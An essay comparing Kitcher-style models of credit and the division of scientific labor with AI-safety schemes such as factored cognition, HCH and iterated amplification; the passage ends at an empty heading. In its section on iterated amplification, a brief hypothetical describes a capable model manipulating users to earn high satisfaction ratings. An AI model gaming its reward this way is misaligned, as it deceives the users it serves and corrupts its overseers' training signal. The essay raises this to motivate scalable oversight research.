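# Rival Research Approaches and Assigned Subtasks: Credit-Driven Diversity in Science Compared with Amplification

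## Splitting a question into parts and spreading people over rival answers

The division of cognitive labor is the distribution of a community's researchers over problems, methods or theories. Philosophers of science have used that name since Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of perfectly sensible scientists might divide its efforts badly. About 25 years later, AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from doing harm, asked a related question: whether many copies of one AI model, each handling a small piece of the thinking, could answer questions that no single copy could, and whether a person could trust the result. Both lines of work put many minds on one question, but the first spreads researchers over rival answers, while the second splits the question into parts.

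A subtask is a piece of a job whose result somebody combines with the others. At a wedding dinner, one cook makes the soup, another the roast and another the cake, and the couple needs all of it. If the roast burns, a second cake doesn't help. Rival approaches are methods, theories or research programs aimed at the same question, of which one may succeed where the others fail. When a family loses its car keys, one person searches the kitchen and another the garden, and the search ends for everybody when one of them finds the keys. *The epistemic significance of diversity* (2019), a survey of the philosophical debate, describes the diversity Kitcher had in mind as a diversity of theories or methods addressing a common problem.

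Splitting a job into more parts that must all be right lowers its chance of success, whereas adding rival approaches raises it. If a job has ten subtasks and each independently has a 90 percent chance of coming out right, the whole job comes out right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). If ten rival approaches each independently have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent. The rivals' advantage depends heavily on their independence, though. If they all rely on the same assumption, their combined chance of success can be no higher than the chance that the assumption is true.

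Whether a split produces rival answers or parts of a question depends on the goal. When people search different rooms of a house to find a set of keys, the rooms are rival answers, and finding the keys in one room is enough. If the goal is to establish that the keys are not in the house, the rooms are parts, because every room has to be searched.

### Kitcher's problem

Kitcher introduced his worry with an example from chemistry. Most European chemists of the early 1770s believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, but by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry" had replaced the phlogiston theory. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence gave phlogiston a probability of 0.51 and the new chemistry 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reversed the two. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, they all back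 phlogiston in the morning and all switch to the new chemistry once the news spreads. No chemist has acted foolishly, but a "philosopher-monarch" in command of the whole workforce would have kept some chemists on each theory because the evidence was so close.

Kitcher calls the distribution of scientists that gives the community its best chance of reaching its goal the community optimum, or CO-distribution. It can differ from the distribution that results when each scientist simply follows the evidence, as it does in the phlogiston story. The probabilities in that story are invented, but his argument depends little on them. Kitcher allows that support for a theory might be a range rather than a number, or that reasonable people might weigh the evidence differently. He needs only the claim that a community is sometimes better off when a minority works on a theory that everybody could reasonably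 rate as the worse one.

Kitcher's real examples are Joseph Priestley, who went on defending phlogiston when hardly anyone else did, and the geologist Alexander du Toit. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous demonstrations that no available force could move continents. Du Toit kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and the theory turned out to be right. Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher still thinks it "no bad thing" that somebody gave phlogiston every last chance. Two cases chosen with hindsight can't show how often stubbornness succeeds, and many holdouts who wasted their careers have presumably been forgotten. The cases do make it plausible that a community with no holdouts runs a real risk.

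### Believing a theory and pursuing it

The problem can look harmless, because chemists could all accept the same theory and still work on different ones. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it in 1977, and philosophers still build on the distinction. *Rationally warranted promise*, for instance, starts from a refined version of it. Accepting a theory means taking it as true, or at least as better supported than its rivals, while pursuing it means spending working hours extending, applying and repairing it. The community needs its members to pursue different theories, and a scientist can surely pursue a theory without accepting it.

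Kitcher accepts the distinction but denies that it solves the problem. He argues that a chemist who aims to hold true beliefs herself should pursue the likelier theory as well as believe it, because work on a false theory tends to lead to more false beliefs. She has a reason to pursue the less likely theory only if she also wants the community to arrive at the truth and sees herself as one worker among many. Kitcher calls the first aim a personal epistemic intention and the second an impersonal one.

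He overlooks that a chemist who works on a doubtful theory and refutes it has learned something true, so even a selfish seeker of truth might find the work worthwhile. But the harder half of the puzzle remains. Everyone can agree that somebody should pursue the weaker theory without agreeing on who. Left to themselves, all of them may reasonably conclude that it should be someone else.

Scientists sometimes spread across rival programs without anyone making a sacrifice. Lichtenstein, in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues from cases in 16th-century astronomy and 20th-century geology and biology that scientists who back different programs often disagree about which theory will be best in the future, or which deals with the most significant data, rather than about which is most successful now. Such a community divides its effort because its members judge prospects differently.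 Workers who are copies of one another may lack this source of diversity.

### Factored cognition and HCH

In AI safety, factored cognition means solving a hard problem by breaking it into many small, mostly independent tasks. The nonprofit Ought, which made the idea its main project in 2018, explains it with a thought experiment on its *Factored Cognition* page. A person with a computer can answer many questions in 15 minutes, but not those that require learning a new subject, such as a technical question about supersymmetry. Suppose the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are just as capable and motivated, and each also has only 15 minutes, but they run so fast that their answers appear immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Each copy can then get 100 assistants of its own, and the process can repeat at each level.

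Two layers of assistants bring the total to 10,101 people, including the one at the top, and about 2,500 hours of thought, which is more than a year of full-time work. A third layer raises this to roughly 120 years. Yet nobody in the tree thinks for more than 15 minutes, and nobody below the top sees more of the problem than the question they received. One person can use what another learns only if it fits into a question or an answer. The main uncertainty about the approach is whether 120 years of thought in 15-minute pieces is worth anything close to 120 years of thought by one scholar.

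Paul Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post that first appeared in January 2016, takes the idea to its limit. He imagines a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offers it as the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he grants that it has plenty of problems.

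The definition sounds circular, and a reader of the post asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh passes each question down unchanged, nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a Hugh who answers what he can and divides the rest. If this Hugh sees that he could prove a mathematical conjecture from lemmas A, B and C, he gives each lemma to a copy of himself. The copy with lemma A needs three smaller lemmas and hands those down. A copy whose lemma is small enough to prove directly sends the proof back up, and a copy can also send back a disproof or report that it got nowhere. Messages run only up and down the tree, so copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without finding out.

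Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a modest version could do with ten levels of people, each thinking for one day and handing down ten questions, for a total of a little over a billion days of work. Christiano guessed that it might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around references to long documents, and added that most people aren't so optimistic. Cousin_it, also relying on intuition, was unconvinced because one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

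### Iterated amplification

HCH is defined as an endless tree of people, which nobody can run. The practical proposal is iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes as a solution to a training problem. Developers can train a model only if they have some signal of how well it is doing. A program can compute who won a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. But no person can take in the whole design of a city's transit system, and the real results arrive years later. Developers then tend to fall back on a measurable stand-in, such as how satisfied users say they are. A capable model that maximizes reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. The general problem is now called scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*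 (2026) defines as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

Training a model to imitate people avoids the stand-in, but it also seems to cap the model at human ability. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get past the cap by changing whom the model imitates. One round goes like this:

1. A person, H, takes a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
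2. A copy of the current model, X, answers it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, for a fixed number of turns.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for H and the copies working together.
4. The developers train X to give, on its own and in one go, the answer that the group gave.

Then the round starts again with the improved model in place of the old one. Step 4 has the name distillation in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarizes Christiano's scheme, and the whole loop fits in one line:

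$$X_{t+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}^H(X_t))$$

At the start X answers at random, so it learns only what H can answer unaided. In the next round H can consult copies of X that can answer those questions, and manages slightly harder ones. If H consults two copies on each question and the training works perfectly, X imitates one person after the first round, three people after the second, seven after the third and 1,023 after the tenth. The developers never assemble 1,023 people, since they run only one layer of delegation at a time, and the finished model does not need to reason through the parts.

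The guest post compares the amplification loop with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero's search runs a neural network many times to find a better move than the network would pick alone, and the network then learns to predict the move the search chose. But amplification has no outside score comparable to winning a game of Go. Christiano and colleagues state explicitly that the standard of a good answer lies only in how H divides the question and combines the pieces. A poor division therefore does more damage than a poor search does in Go, where losing a game can reveal the mistake.

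Their experiments could not test for that danger because they ran the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. A hand-written program also divided the problems in place of a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as an open question which tasks can be usefully divided.

### What the tree leaves out

Suppose a good phlogiston chemist of 1780 is at the top of such a tree. The chemist asks sensible subquestions: how much phlogiston charcoal holds, how it leaves a burning candle, and why metals gain weight when heated if they are losing phlogiston. The copies work carefully. One may report no progress on the metals, and the chemist reasonably notes an unsolved problem and combines the other answers. In a community of rivals, Lavoisier is meanwhile asking different questions, and his success eventually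 shows the phlogiston chemists that they had divided up the wrong problem. The tree as described has nobody in his position, because every copy shares the chemist's opinion of which theory looks best and sees only its own piece.

The comparison between the two arrangements therefore depends on what error correction is lost when a tree of delegated questions replaces a community of rivals, and on whether the tree can supply it in another way. The design allows the tree to do so, since the person at the top could give phlogiston to one copy and the new chemistry to another, or ask a copy to attack the way the question was divided. But that person, whose judgment is in doubt, has to think of asking.

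Kitcher thinks the desire for credit, the recognition and prizes that come with a discovery, can draw some scientists away from the crowded approach. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, found that credit models like his don't hold up when their simplifying assumptions are loosened, which gives some support to relying on institutions, such as funding rules, to keep approaches diverse. Christiano and colleagues see the absence of rivalry among copies as an advantage, since nobody has to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences" among them. Critics of delegation think hard problems are difficult to divide cleanly, even when the workers get along. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, want groups of diverse AI agents because they think such groups search more widely and settle on an answer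 less hastily. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, have AI research groups compete for grants of computing time instead of taking assignments from a planner, though they haven't yet compared the two arrangements on equal budgets.

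## The case for credit: how ambition spreads scientists over approaches

Kitcher argues for credit with a story about a "very important molecule", or VIM, whose structure many chemists want to know. They can either use X-ray photographs to rule out arrangements of its atoms, or guess at the structure and test their guesses by building toy-like models. Everybody agrees that a lone chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses them. But only model building could have worked, and the chemists "are still working on the problem".

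VIM clearly represents DNA, which Muldoon and Weisberg call Kitcher's motivating case. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's structure in 1953 by building models, but Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work guided them, so the real methods were less separate than those in Kitcher's story.

The story is about methods because the mathematics is simpler for them than for theories. Kitcher gets a similar result for rival theories by assuming that scientists want to be remembered as early supporters of the winning theory.

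### Two methods and twenty chemists

The model needs a return function for each method, which gives the chance that the method succeeds as a function of how many people work on it. The chance is zero if nobody works on the method, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling, because some methods would fail however many people tried them. (The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that extra people can also do harm, for instance by crowding a field site and disturbing the animals under study. The model ignores this.) The simplest function with the right shape is

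$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

where $n$ is the number of people on method $i$, $p_i$ is the ceiling, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. One way to read the formula is that the method is sound with probability $p_i$, and if it is sound, each chemist working on it has an independent chance of $1 - e^{-k}$ of finding the answer. With $k = 0.2$, that chance is about 18 percent. The first few chemists help a lot, while later ones mostly find what somebody else would have found anyway.

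For simplicity, Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one and that the two methods never both succeed. The community's chance of success is then the sum of the two methods' chances.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, X-rays have a ceiling of 60 percent, model building has a ceiling of 30 percent, and $k$ is 0.2 for both. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, the community's chance of finding the structure is 58.9 percent. The X-ray method is so close to its ceiling that the twentieth chemist adds only about a quarter of a percentage point. If that chemist built models instead, they would add 5.4 points.

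The best division is the one at which moving a chemist in either direction no longer helps. Setting the gain from one more X-ray chemist equal to the gain from one more model builder gives Kitcher's formula for the community optimum:

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Here $N$ is the whole workforce, $p_1$ is the X-ray ceiling and $p_2$ is the ceiling for models. In the example $n$ is 11.7, so after rounding, 12 chemists should use X-rays and 8 should build models, which raises the community's chance to 78.5 percent.

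Splitting the workforce is best only if $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2$ is smaller than $kN$, which requires a large workforce, methods that respond quickly to effort, or ceilings that are fairly close. With these same methods, a community of four chemists should put all four on X-rays. A fifth chemist would add more by building models (5.4 points) than by joining the X-ray work (4.9 points).

Nobody in the story has a reason to be that fifth chemist. A chemist who wants to follow the method that finds the answer compares a 59 percent chance of success for X-rays with a 5 percent chance for building models alone, and joins the X-ray chemists. She considers the group's chance of success but ignores how little she adds to it.

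### The prize lottery

Kitcher imagines a neighboring country where the chemists are "ruthless egoists" who all want the prize for discovering the structure. He assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone who used it is equally likely to win. If $n$ chemists use method $i$, it succeeds with probability $p_i(n)$, so each of them has a $p_i(n)/n$ chance of winning the prize.

An egoist switches methods whenever it improves the chance of winning. Kitcher calls a distribution bilaterally stable if nobody on either method can gain by switching alone. With $n$ chemists on X-rays, it is stable if both of these hold:

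$$\frac{p_1(n)}{n} \ge \frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p_2(N-n)}{N-n} \ge \frac{p_1(n+1)}{n+1}$$

The left-hand condition keeps X-ray chemists from leaving, and the right-hand one does the same for model builders. The "+1" is there because a chemist who switches makes the other lottery one ticket more crowded. In the example, the chemists' choices look like this:

| On X-rays | Building models | An X-ray chemist's chance of the prize | Chance after switching to models | Community's chance of success |
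|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.9% | 5.4% | 58.9% |
| 18 | 2 | 3.2% | 4.5% | 68.3% |
| 16 | 4 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 74.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 3.8% | 3.5% | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 4.5% | 2.8% | 78.5% |

The first chemist to switch from X-rays to model building nearly doubles her chance of the prize. Others follow until 15 chemists are on X-rays and 5 are building models. At that point, a sixth model builder would lower her own chance by switching. Although each chemist acts in her own interest and nobody coordinates them, the community's chance of success rises from 58.9 to 76.0 percent, close to the best possible 78.5.

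The egoists stop short of the optimum because a chemist who joins a method takes part of her chance of the prize from colleagues already there. At 12 and 8, a model builder has a 3.0 percent chance of the prize and would have 4.3 percent among the X-ray chemists. She switches, although this lowers the community's chance of success by about a third of a percentage point. With return functions of this shape and the same $k$ for both methods, credit always leaves too many people on the favorite.

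Kitcher offers a shortcut for finding the stable point, $n^* = p_1N/(p_1+p_2)$, which divides the egoists in proportion to the two ceilings. The shortcut treats both methods as if they had already reached their ceilings, so it is accurate only if $e^{-kp_2N/(p_1+p_2)}$ is close to zero, as it is when $k$ is large. In the example this quantity is 0.26, and the shortcut gives 13.3 chemists on X-rays when the true number is 15. With $k = 1$ the egoists settle at 14 and 6, much closer to the estimate, and their chance of success is 89.9 percent out of a possible 90.0. With $k$ this large, a few chemists are enough to bring a method close to its ceiling, so almost any split that leaves a few on each method does about as well.

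### When a lone deserter gets nowhere

So far the first person to try a neglected method has been the one who adds most to it. Often the first person gets almost nowhere, because the method needs equipment or several kinds of skill. Kitcher covers this case with an S-shaped return function, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

$$p_i(n) = \frac{p_i}{k^2N^2}\left(3n^2 - \frac{2n^3}{kN}\right) \text{ for } n < kN, \qquad p_i(n) = p_i \text{ for } n \ge kN$$

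Here $k$ is the share of the workforce that a method needs to reach its ceiling. With 20 chemists, the same ceilings as before and $k = 0.3$, six people are enough for either method to reach its ceiling. The community could therefore get the full 90 percent by putting at least six people on each.

If everybody starts on X-rays, however, the egoists all stay there. Each has a 3.0 percent chance of the prize, and one who left alone to build models would have only 2.2 percent. The community's chance therefore stays at 60 percent. If two chemists leave together, each of them has a 3.9 percent chance. Others then improve their own chances by following one at a time, until six people are building models.

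Larger communities are harder to move to a new method. With 40 chemists and the same $k$, three have to switch together before switching benefits them. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory, where a director who changes methods brings along enough graduate students to make the new method worth pursuing. He concludes that a little local autocracy can make the whole community more flexible. This is a concession in an argument for ambition, because the model now depends on someone who can tell others what to work on.

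### Why only the first discoverer gets credit

Kitcher's two methods never both succeed, so it doesn't matter in his model which would have succeeded first. In real science it matters a great deal. The sociologist Robert Merton described in 1957 how scientists fight over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. These fights arise from the priority rule, which gives the first discoverer the credit and a runner-up little or nothing. The rule looks harsh and rather wasteful, since someone who reaches the same result a week later may have worked as hard and been as clever.

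In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Michael Strevens (2003) explains the priority rule as a way of allocating effort. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, say he takes the view of a central planner who asks which system of rewards would send scientists where society needs them. Rewarding effort or talent wouldn't do this, because a hard-working or talented scientist would earn as much on a hopeless approach as on a good one. The planner therefore wants rewards to depend on results.

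Strevens compares several reward systems. In one, which he calls Marge, a scientist's reward depends on her marginal contribution, or how much she personally adds to her project's chance of success. A chemist who joins a crowded method under Marge earns only what she adds and takes nothing from her colleagues' share, which removes the flaw in the prize lottery. Kitcher's twenty chemists would settle at exactly 12 on one method and 8 on the other.

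Marge has its own flaw if both approaches may work and the second success is worthless. It rewards the model builders for succeeding even when the X-ray chemists have already found the structure. The planner would put a few more people on the favorite than Marge does, because the favorite is likelier to make the other approach redundant. The priority rule also shifts people toward the favorite. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, summarizes the argument as a comparison between rewarding every program for its expected achievements and rewarding only the first to succeed. Scientists spread out under both systems, but more of them join the program likelier to succeed when only the first success counts.

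The effect appears in a version of Kitcher's example with 200 chemists, each a tenth as effective as in the original, whose two methods succeed or fail independently. Suppose that when both methods work, each is equally likely to succeed first. The best division then has 131 chemists working on X-rays. Under Marge, 117 do, and adding the priority rule raises this to 122. The benefit is small in this example, since the community's chance of success is 65.3 percent under Marge, 65.5 percent with the priority rule and 65.6 percent with the best division.

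The benefit also depends on how the winners share the credit. Strevens assumes that people on the winning program receive credit in proportion to their contributions. If they instead have equal chances of getting the credit, as in Kitcher's model, too many scientists join the favored program even without the priority rule, and the rule draws in more. Among the original 20 chemists, it raises the number working on X-rays from 15 to 17 and lowers the community's chance of success from 65.2 to 63.7 percent.

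Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes the choice of project from the point of view of a scientist who wants to be first. The chance of success draws her toward the best project, and the chance of beating everyone else draws her toward a less crowded one. Strevens explains why a community might want the balance between these two pulls to depend on winning a race.

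His argument assumes that the winner contributes everything and the runner-up nothing. This assumption seems about right for the structure of a molecule, which only needs to be discovered once. It is less convincing for vaccines, because a second vaccine might suit patients whom the first doesn't. Romero objects that for many experimental findings, a second success is the best evidence that the first was real.

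Real rewards are also less unequal than the priority rule implies. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, a study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, uses the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, to follow races in structural biology, the modern version of the search for VIM. Teams that lost a race were less likely to publish in a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations, so a runner-up apparently keeps most of the recognition. If citations are a fair measure of credit, scientists face incentives somewhere between Marge and the strict priority rule, and in the 200-chemist example the allocations under those two differ by only five people.

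### Skewing the credit on purpose

A community that can set its own rewards can change the split that an equal prize produces. In Kitcher's example, if the prize for finding the structure with models is worth 50% more than the prize for finding it with X-rays, the 20 egoists settle at 12 and 8, which is the optimum. The prize for the less promising method is larger because too few people would otherwise choose it, not because they deserve more for using it.

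In 2011, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren analyzed this kind of adjustment in a model where researchers pick projects to maximize their own credit. According to *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012), they mainly found that communities may have to "over-reward their key scientific challenges" to make sure that self-interested researchers solve them. This may explain why academics give very technical problems extra prestige, a habit that irritates many people. If credit only matched a problem's importance, too few people might risk their time on it.

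Merton used the name "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Kleinberg and Oren also concluded that such seemingly unfair credit can support an efficient spread of scientists, according to *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016).

Suppose Kitcher's chemists differ in fame, and that if several of them find the structure by the same method, the most famous gets all the credit. A junior chemist then wins only if the method works, she finds the answer, and every more famous colleague using that method misses it. The chance of this equals the amount she adds to the community's chance of success, so if she is ambitious she chooses the method where she adds the most. The four most famous chemists choose X-rays, the fifth builds models, and the whole group splits 12 to 8 between the two. This unfair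 rule works because juniors can no longer hope to get credit for an answer that a more famous colleague finds by the same method.

As Bergstrom and colleagues also report, Kleinberg and Oren showed that adjusting the credit system cannot always produce the best distribution of scientists over approaches. A community can change the size of its prizes and the rules for sharing them, but its scientists may differ in too many ways for those changes to be enough.

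Bergstrom and colleagues study the related case of scientists who can ignore a big problem and carry on with their ordinary work. They imagine three specialists in ancient languages who could join a race to decipher newly discovered symbols. Alice is the strongest, Bob is a little stronger than Carol, and each would give up the same amount to enter. Entering is worthwhile for two people but not for three, so the entrants will be Alice and either Bob or Carol, depending on which of those two enters first. Alice and Bob would solve the problem sooner, and the paper gives reasons to expect that pair, but either outcome is stable. Competition for credit can therefore leave the result partly to chance, even when everyone has the same information and seeks the same prize.

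### Credit as a cure for the wrong motive

The strength of Kitcher's argument is that it requires so little of the chemists. They don't need to be noble or take orders, and they don't need to agree on who should work on the less promising method, because doing so is no longer a sacrifice. Kitcher also doesn't rely on ambition alone. He lists perseverance, national loyalty and political commitment among the other things that may keep people on unpopular approaches.

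The model does, however, assume that the chemists all have the same correct estimates of both return functions and all know how many people are working on each method. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the credit models depend on these two assumptions. Kitcher had already defended them as idealizations of a familiar kind. Working scientists often sense that a method is overcrowded, or that it has no chance without a few more people, and the model replaces this rough sense with numbers. Kitcher suggests that if both methods have a long record on similar molecules, their past success rates are a reasonable guide to those numbers.

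Under the model's assumptions, credit works by giving scientists a reason to switch approaches. The X-ray chemists of the first country were as well informed as the egoists in the neighboring country, and any of them could have worked out that somebody should be building models. They failed because none of them had a reason to be that person. The prize gave the egoists that reason but no new information. If the whole community had underrated model building, the egoists would have underrated it too, and too few of them would have left X-rays.

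A director with the same estimates and an obedient workforce would do at least as well as the egoists, since the director can choose any distribution, including theirs. In the example, the director sends 12 people to X-rays and 8 to models. In the S-shaped case, where no egoist wants to leave on their own, the director moves six people at once. Kitcher's philosopher-monarch, who has "an unerring eye" for the merits of theories, is such a director. Whoever skews the credit needs nearly the same knowledge. To work out that a success with models should earn 50 percent more credit, a prize committee has to know both ceilings and how quickly each method responds to effort, and with that knowledge it could assign the scientists itself.

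Workers who care only about the community's success may not even need a director. Suppose that the 20 chemists all want somebody to find the structure, don't mind who, and cannot talk to one another. Each picks X-rays with a probability of 60 percent and models otherwise. Their average chance of success is 77.3 percent, a little better than the 76.0 percent that the egoists reach by competing. Choosing at random does slightly worse than having a director because the split is sometimes lopsided, but nobody switches back to the favorite approach to get a better chance at the prize.

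Kitcher's model may give no reason to add a contest for credit among copies of one AI model that share a goal and have no careers to advance, provided that something prompts them to draw lots instead of all choosing the favorite approach. It does give a good reason for human scientists, who have careers, because few communities have a monarch whom everyone obeys and few people will let a coin toss decide how they spend years of work.

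## The case for institutions: why ambition alone may not keep approaches diverse

When an approach needs several people at once, nobody in Kitcher's own model takes it up until the head of a laboratory moves a whole group. In the S-shaped example with 20 chemists, a laboratory of four that switches together raises each member's chance of the prize from 3.0 to 5.6 percent, so the head should have little trouble persuading them.

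Laboratory heads are less help in a large field. Suppose that 200 chemists all use X-rays and that model building needs 60 people to reach its ceiling, the same 30 percent share as before. Fourteen chemists who switched together would still lose, but 15 would gain, and few laboratory heads can tell 15 researchers to change methods. A funder could pay for a group of that size, or several laboratories could agree to move together, but somebody would have to arrange the switch.

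Several philosophers think institutions matter more than Kitcher's argument suggests. They hold that how scientists divide among rival approaches depends mostly on who hears about whose work, on the scientists' temperaments, and on funders, laboratories and hiring committees. They accept that scientists want credit, but think this desire can crowd researchers together as easily as it spreads them out.

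### Funders, hiring and the cost of switching

Kitcher treated his philosopher-monarch as a useful fiction, and later modelers often wrote as though individual scientists alone determined how research was divided. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) objects that many institutions operate between these two extremes. He cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who pointed out in 1999 that funding agencies can encourage diversity by paying for it. The mathematics Kitcher used also began as advice to an administrator. Charles Sanders Peirce worked it out in the 1870s for the superintendent of the US Coast Survey, who had to divide resources between scientists.

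Viola's main example is the Human Brain Project, a European Commission flagship that set out to simulate a brain on computers, starting from single neurons. In July 2014, almost 800 European scientists signed an open letter against the plan, partly because it neglected cognitive neuroscience, which starts from the brain's functions and works down. The dispute resembles Kitcher's story of the very important molecule, with the simulation corresponding to the toy models, but the Commission had much more say in the outcome than any individual neuroscientist. The case is good evidence that funders shape the division of labor, though not that they shape it well. Viola thinks national research assessments usually discourage unorthodox work.

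He also objects that Kitcher's chemists change methods without any time or effort. A real crystallographer who takes up model building may need weeks to read the literature and prepare her laboratory, and training for a new kind of experiment can take months. These demands could stop the chance of a prize from dividing Kitcher's 20 chemists between methods. If retraining halves a chemist's chance of winning with models, the one who would have been first to leave X-rays stays, and so does everyone else.

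Viola concludes that it is easiest to spread researchers across approaches before they specialize. A community that wants rival approaches should offer different doctoral programs and hire people committed to different methods. Hiring decisions also have lasting effects because today's professors choose tomorrow's, and a Copernican astronomer is unlikely to hire a Ptolemaic one. The drawback is that somebody has to decide years ahead how much unorthodoxy a field will need, and Viola doubts that anyone has clear intuitions about that.

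### What the chemists would have to know

In Kitcher's model, every chemist knows how many people are working on each method. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that this may be roughly true in a small field, such as the search for the structure of DNA, but not in most of science. To test how much this assumption matters, they simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal rewards and equal ceilings. The scientists earned credit for what they personally added, as in Strevens's Marge scheme. Each had a place on a 35-by-35 map, where distance represented lack of communication, and could see only colleagues within a certain radius.

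When every scientist could see all the others, they divided themselves between the projects as the theory predicts. When the radius fell to 12 units, or a little over a third of the community, most of them chose the easier project. Below 7 units, or about an eighth of the community, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees 60 people on the easy project thinks she can still add a lot to it, because she doesn't know about the hundreds of others.

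These scientists reason crudely, though, because they act as if the colleagues they can't see didn't exist. Muldoon and Weisberg considered letting them treat the visible colleagues as a sample of the whole field, but rejected the idea because scientists mostly meet people who work on similar things, and because nobody knows how large the field is. Neither reason seems decisive. Even a rough guess at the field's size would presumably remove much of the error. And a chemist who mostly meets other X-ray chemists would overestimate how many people work on X-rays, which would give her more reason to switch to another approach.

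Kitcher's chemists also agree on the odds. Muldoon and Weisberg find it hard to say what these odds could be, since phlogiston chemistry never had any real chance of explaining how substances react. If the return functions are only bets, scientists have little reason to agree on them. In a second test, the simulated scientists therefore disagreed about how easy the projects were, although their average opinion was correct. This put between 1 and 12 percent of the 500 scientists on the wrong project, usually because too many chose the easier one. With only 50 scientists, even slight disagreement put about 17 percent on the wrong project, this time the harder one.

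A mistake that everybody shares does more damage. Suppose Kitcher's 20 chemists all believe that the ceiling is 70 percent for X-rays and 20 percent for models, when the true ceilings are 60 and 30 percent. The egoists then settle with 19 on X-rays and one building models. Their chance of finding the structure is 64.1 percent, compared with 76.0 percent if they had known the true ceilings.

### When a crowd makes an approach more attractive

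In Kitcher's lottery, each new arrival on a method lowers the chances of the people already using it. But scientists often welcome newcomers, because a larger group means more collaborators, conferences and shared techniques. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that Kitcher's model leaves this out because all his chemists share one standard, a view of which problems matter and what counts as solving them. If a field has several standards, members of one school may care little about a success in another, and a prize's value depends on how many people belong to the school that awards it. Members of a school therefore gain when it grows, even though they compete for its prizes.

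In their simulation, each scientist $n$ gives each school $j$ a score and contributes to the school with the highest one:

$$\pi_{jn}(t) = p_{jn} + c\,\hat{E}_j(t)$$

Here $p_{jn}$ is the scientist's personal taste for the school, a number between 0 and 1, $\hat{E}_j(t)$ is the school's share of the field's output so far, with older work counting for less, and $c$ is the weight scientists give to size. With 1,000 scientists, five schools and $c = 0$, the schools stay about equal. If $c$ is 1 or more, one school ends up with all the scientists, because the bonus for its size outweighs any difference in taste. Early accidents determine which school this is. When $c$ is 0.75 and young scientists replace old ones, a school can attract over 40 percent of the field and later lose its lead.

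De Langhe and Greiff borrowed the mathematics from studies of how a technical standard such as VHS beats a rival like Betamax. Nobody seems to have measured $c$ for a real science, so the simulation can't show how often scientists would crowd into one approach. It does show that Kitcher's conclusion depends on newcomers to an approach competing with the scientists already there more than they help them.

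Strevens defended the priority rule but later argued that real scientists herd, with too many of them working on mainstream projects. As Viola summarizes the argument, many projects have no objective measure of success for years, so other scientists must judge them. They may underrate work on an unpopular project, and its funding may end before it has anything undeniable to show. An ambitious scientist who foresees this will choose a popular project.

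Copying theories that look successful may also mislead scientists. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated scientists whose theories are small neural networks. The scientists could check a theory only against data they had collected, whereas Louis and Dubova could check it against the simulated world itself. Across 2,301 runs, a stronger preference for copying apparently successful theories improved the worst theories (a correlation of 0.36), damaged the best ones (-0.57), and barely changed the average. The scientists abandoned bad ideas but also stopped exploring widely enough to find better ones. The simulation has no prizes, but a committee that awards credit would see the same misleading signs of success.

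Credit can crowd scientists onto the same problem as well as the same approach. Bergstrom and colleagues note that a scientist joins a race for a big problem if her own chance of winning justifies her costs. Society should care instead about how much sooner the answer will arrive because she joined, so too many or too few people may enter. The model also does not address whether the strong groups most likely to enter would try different approaches.

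### Careers that favor safe work

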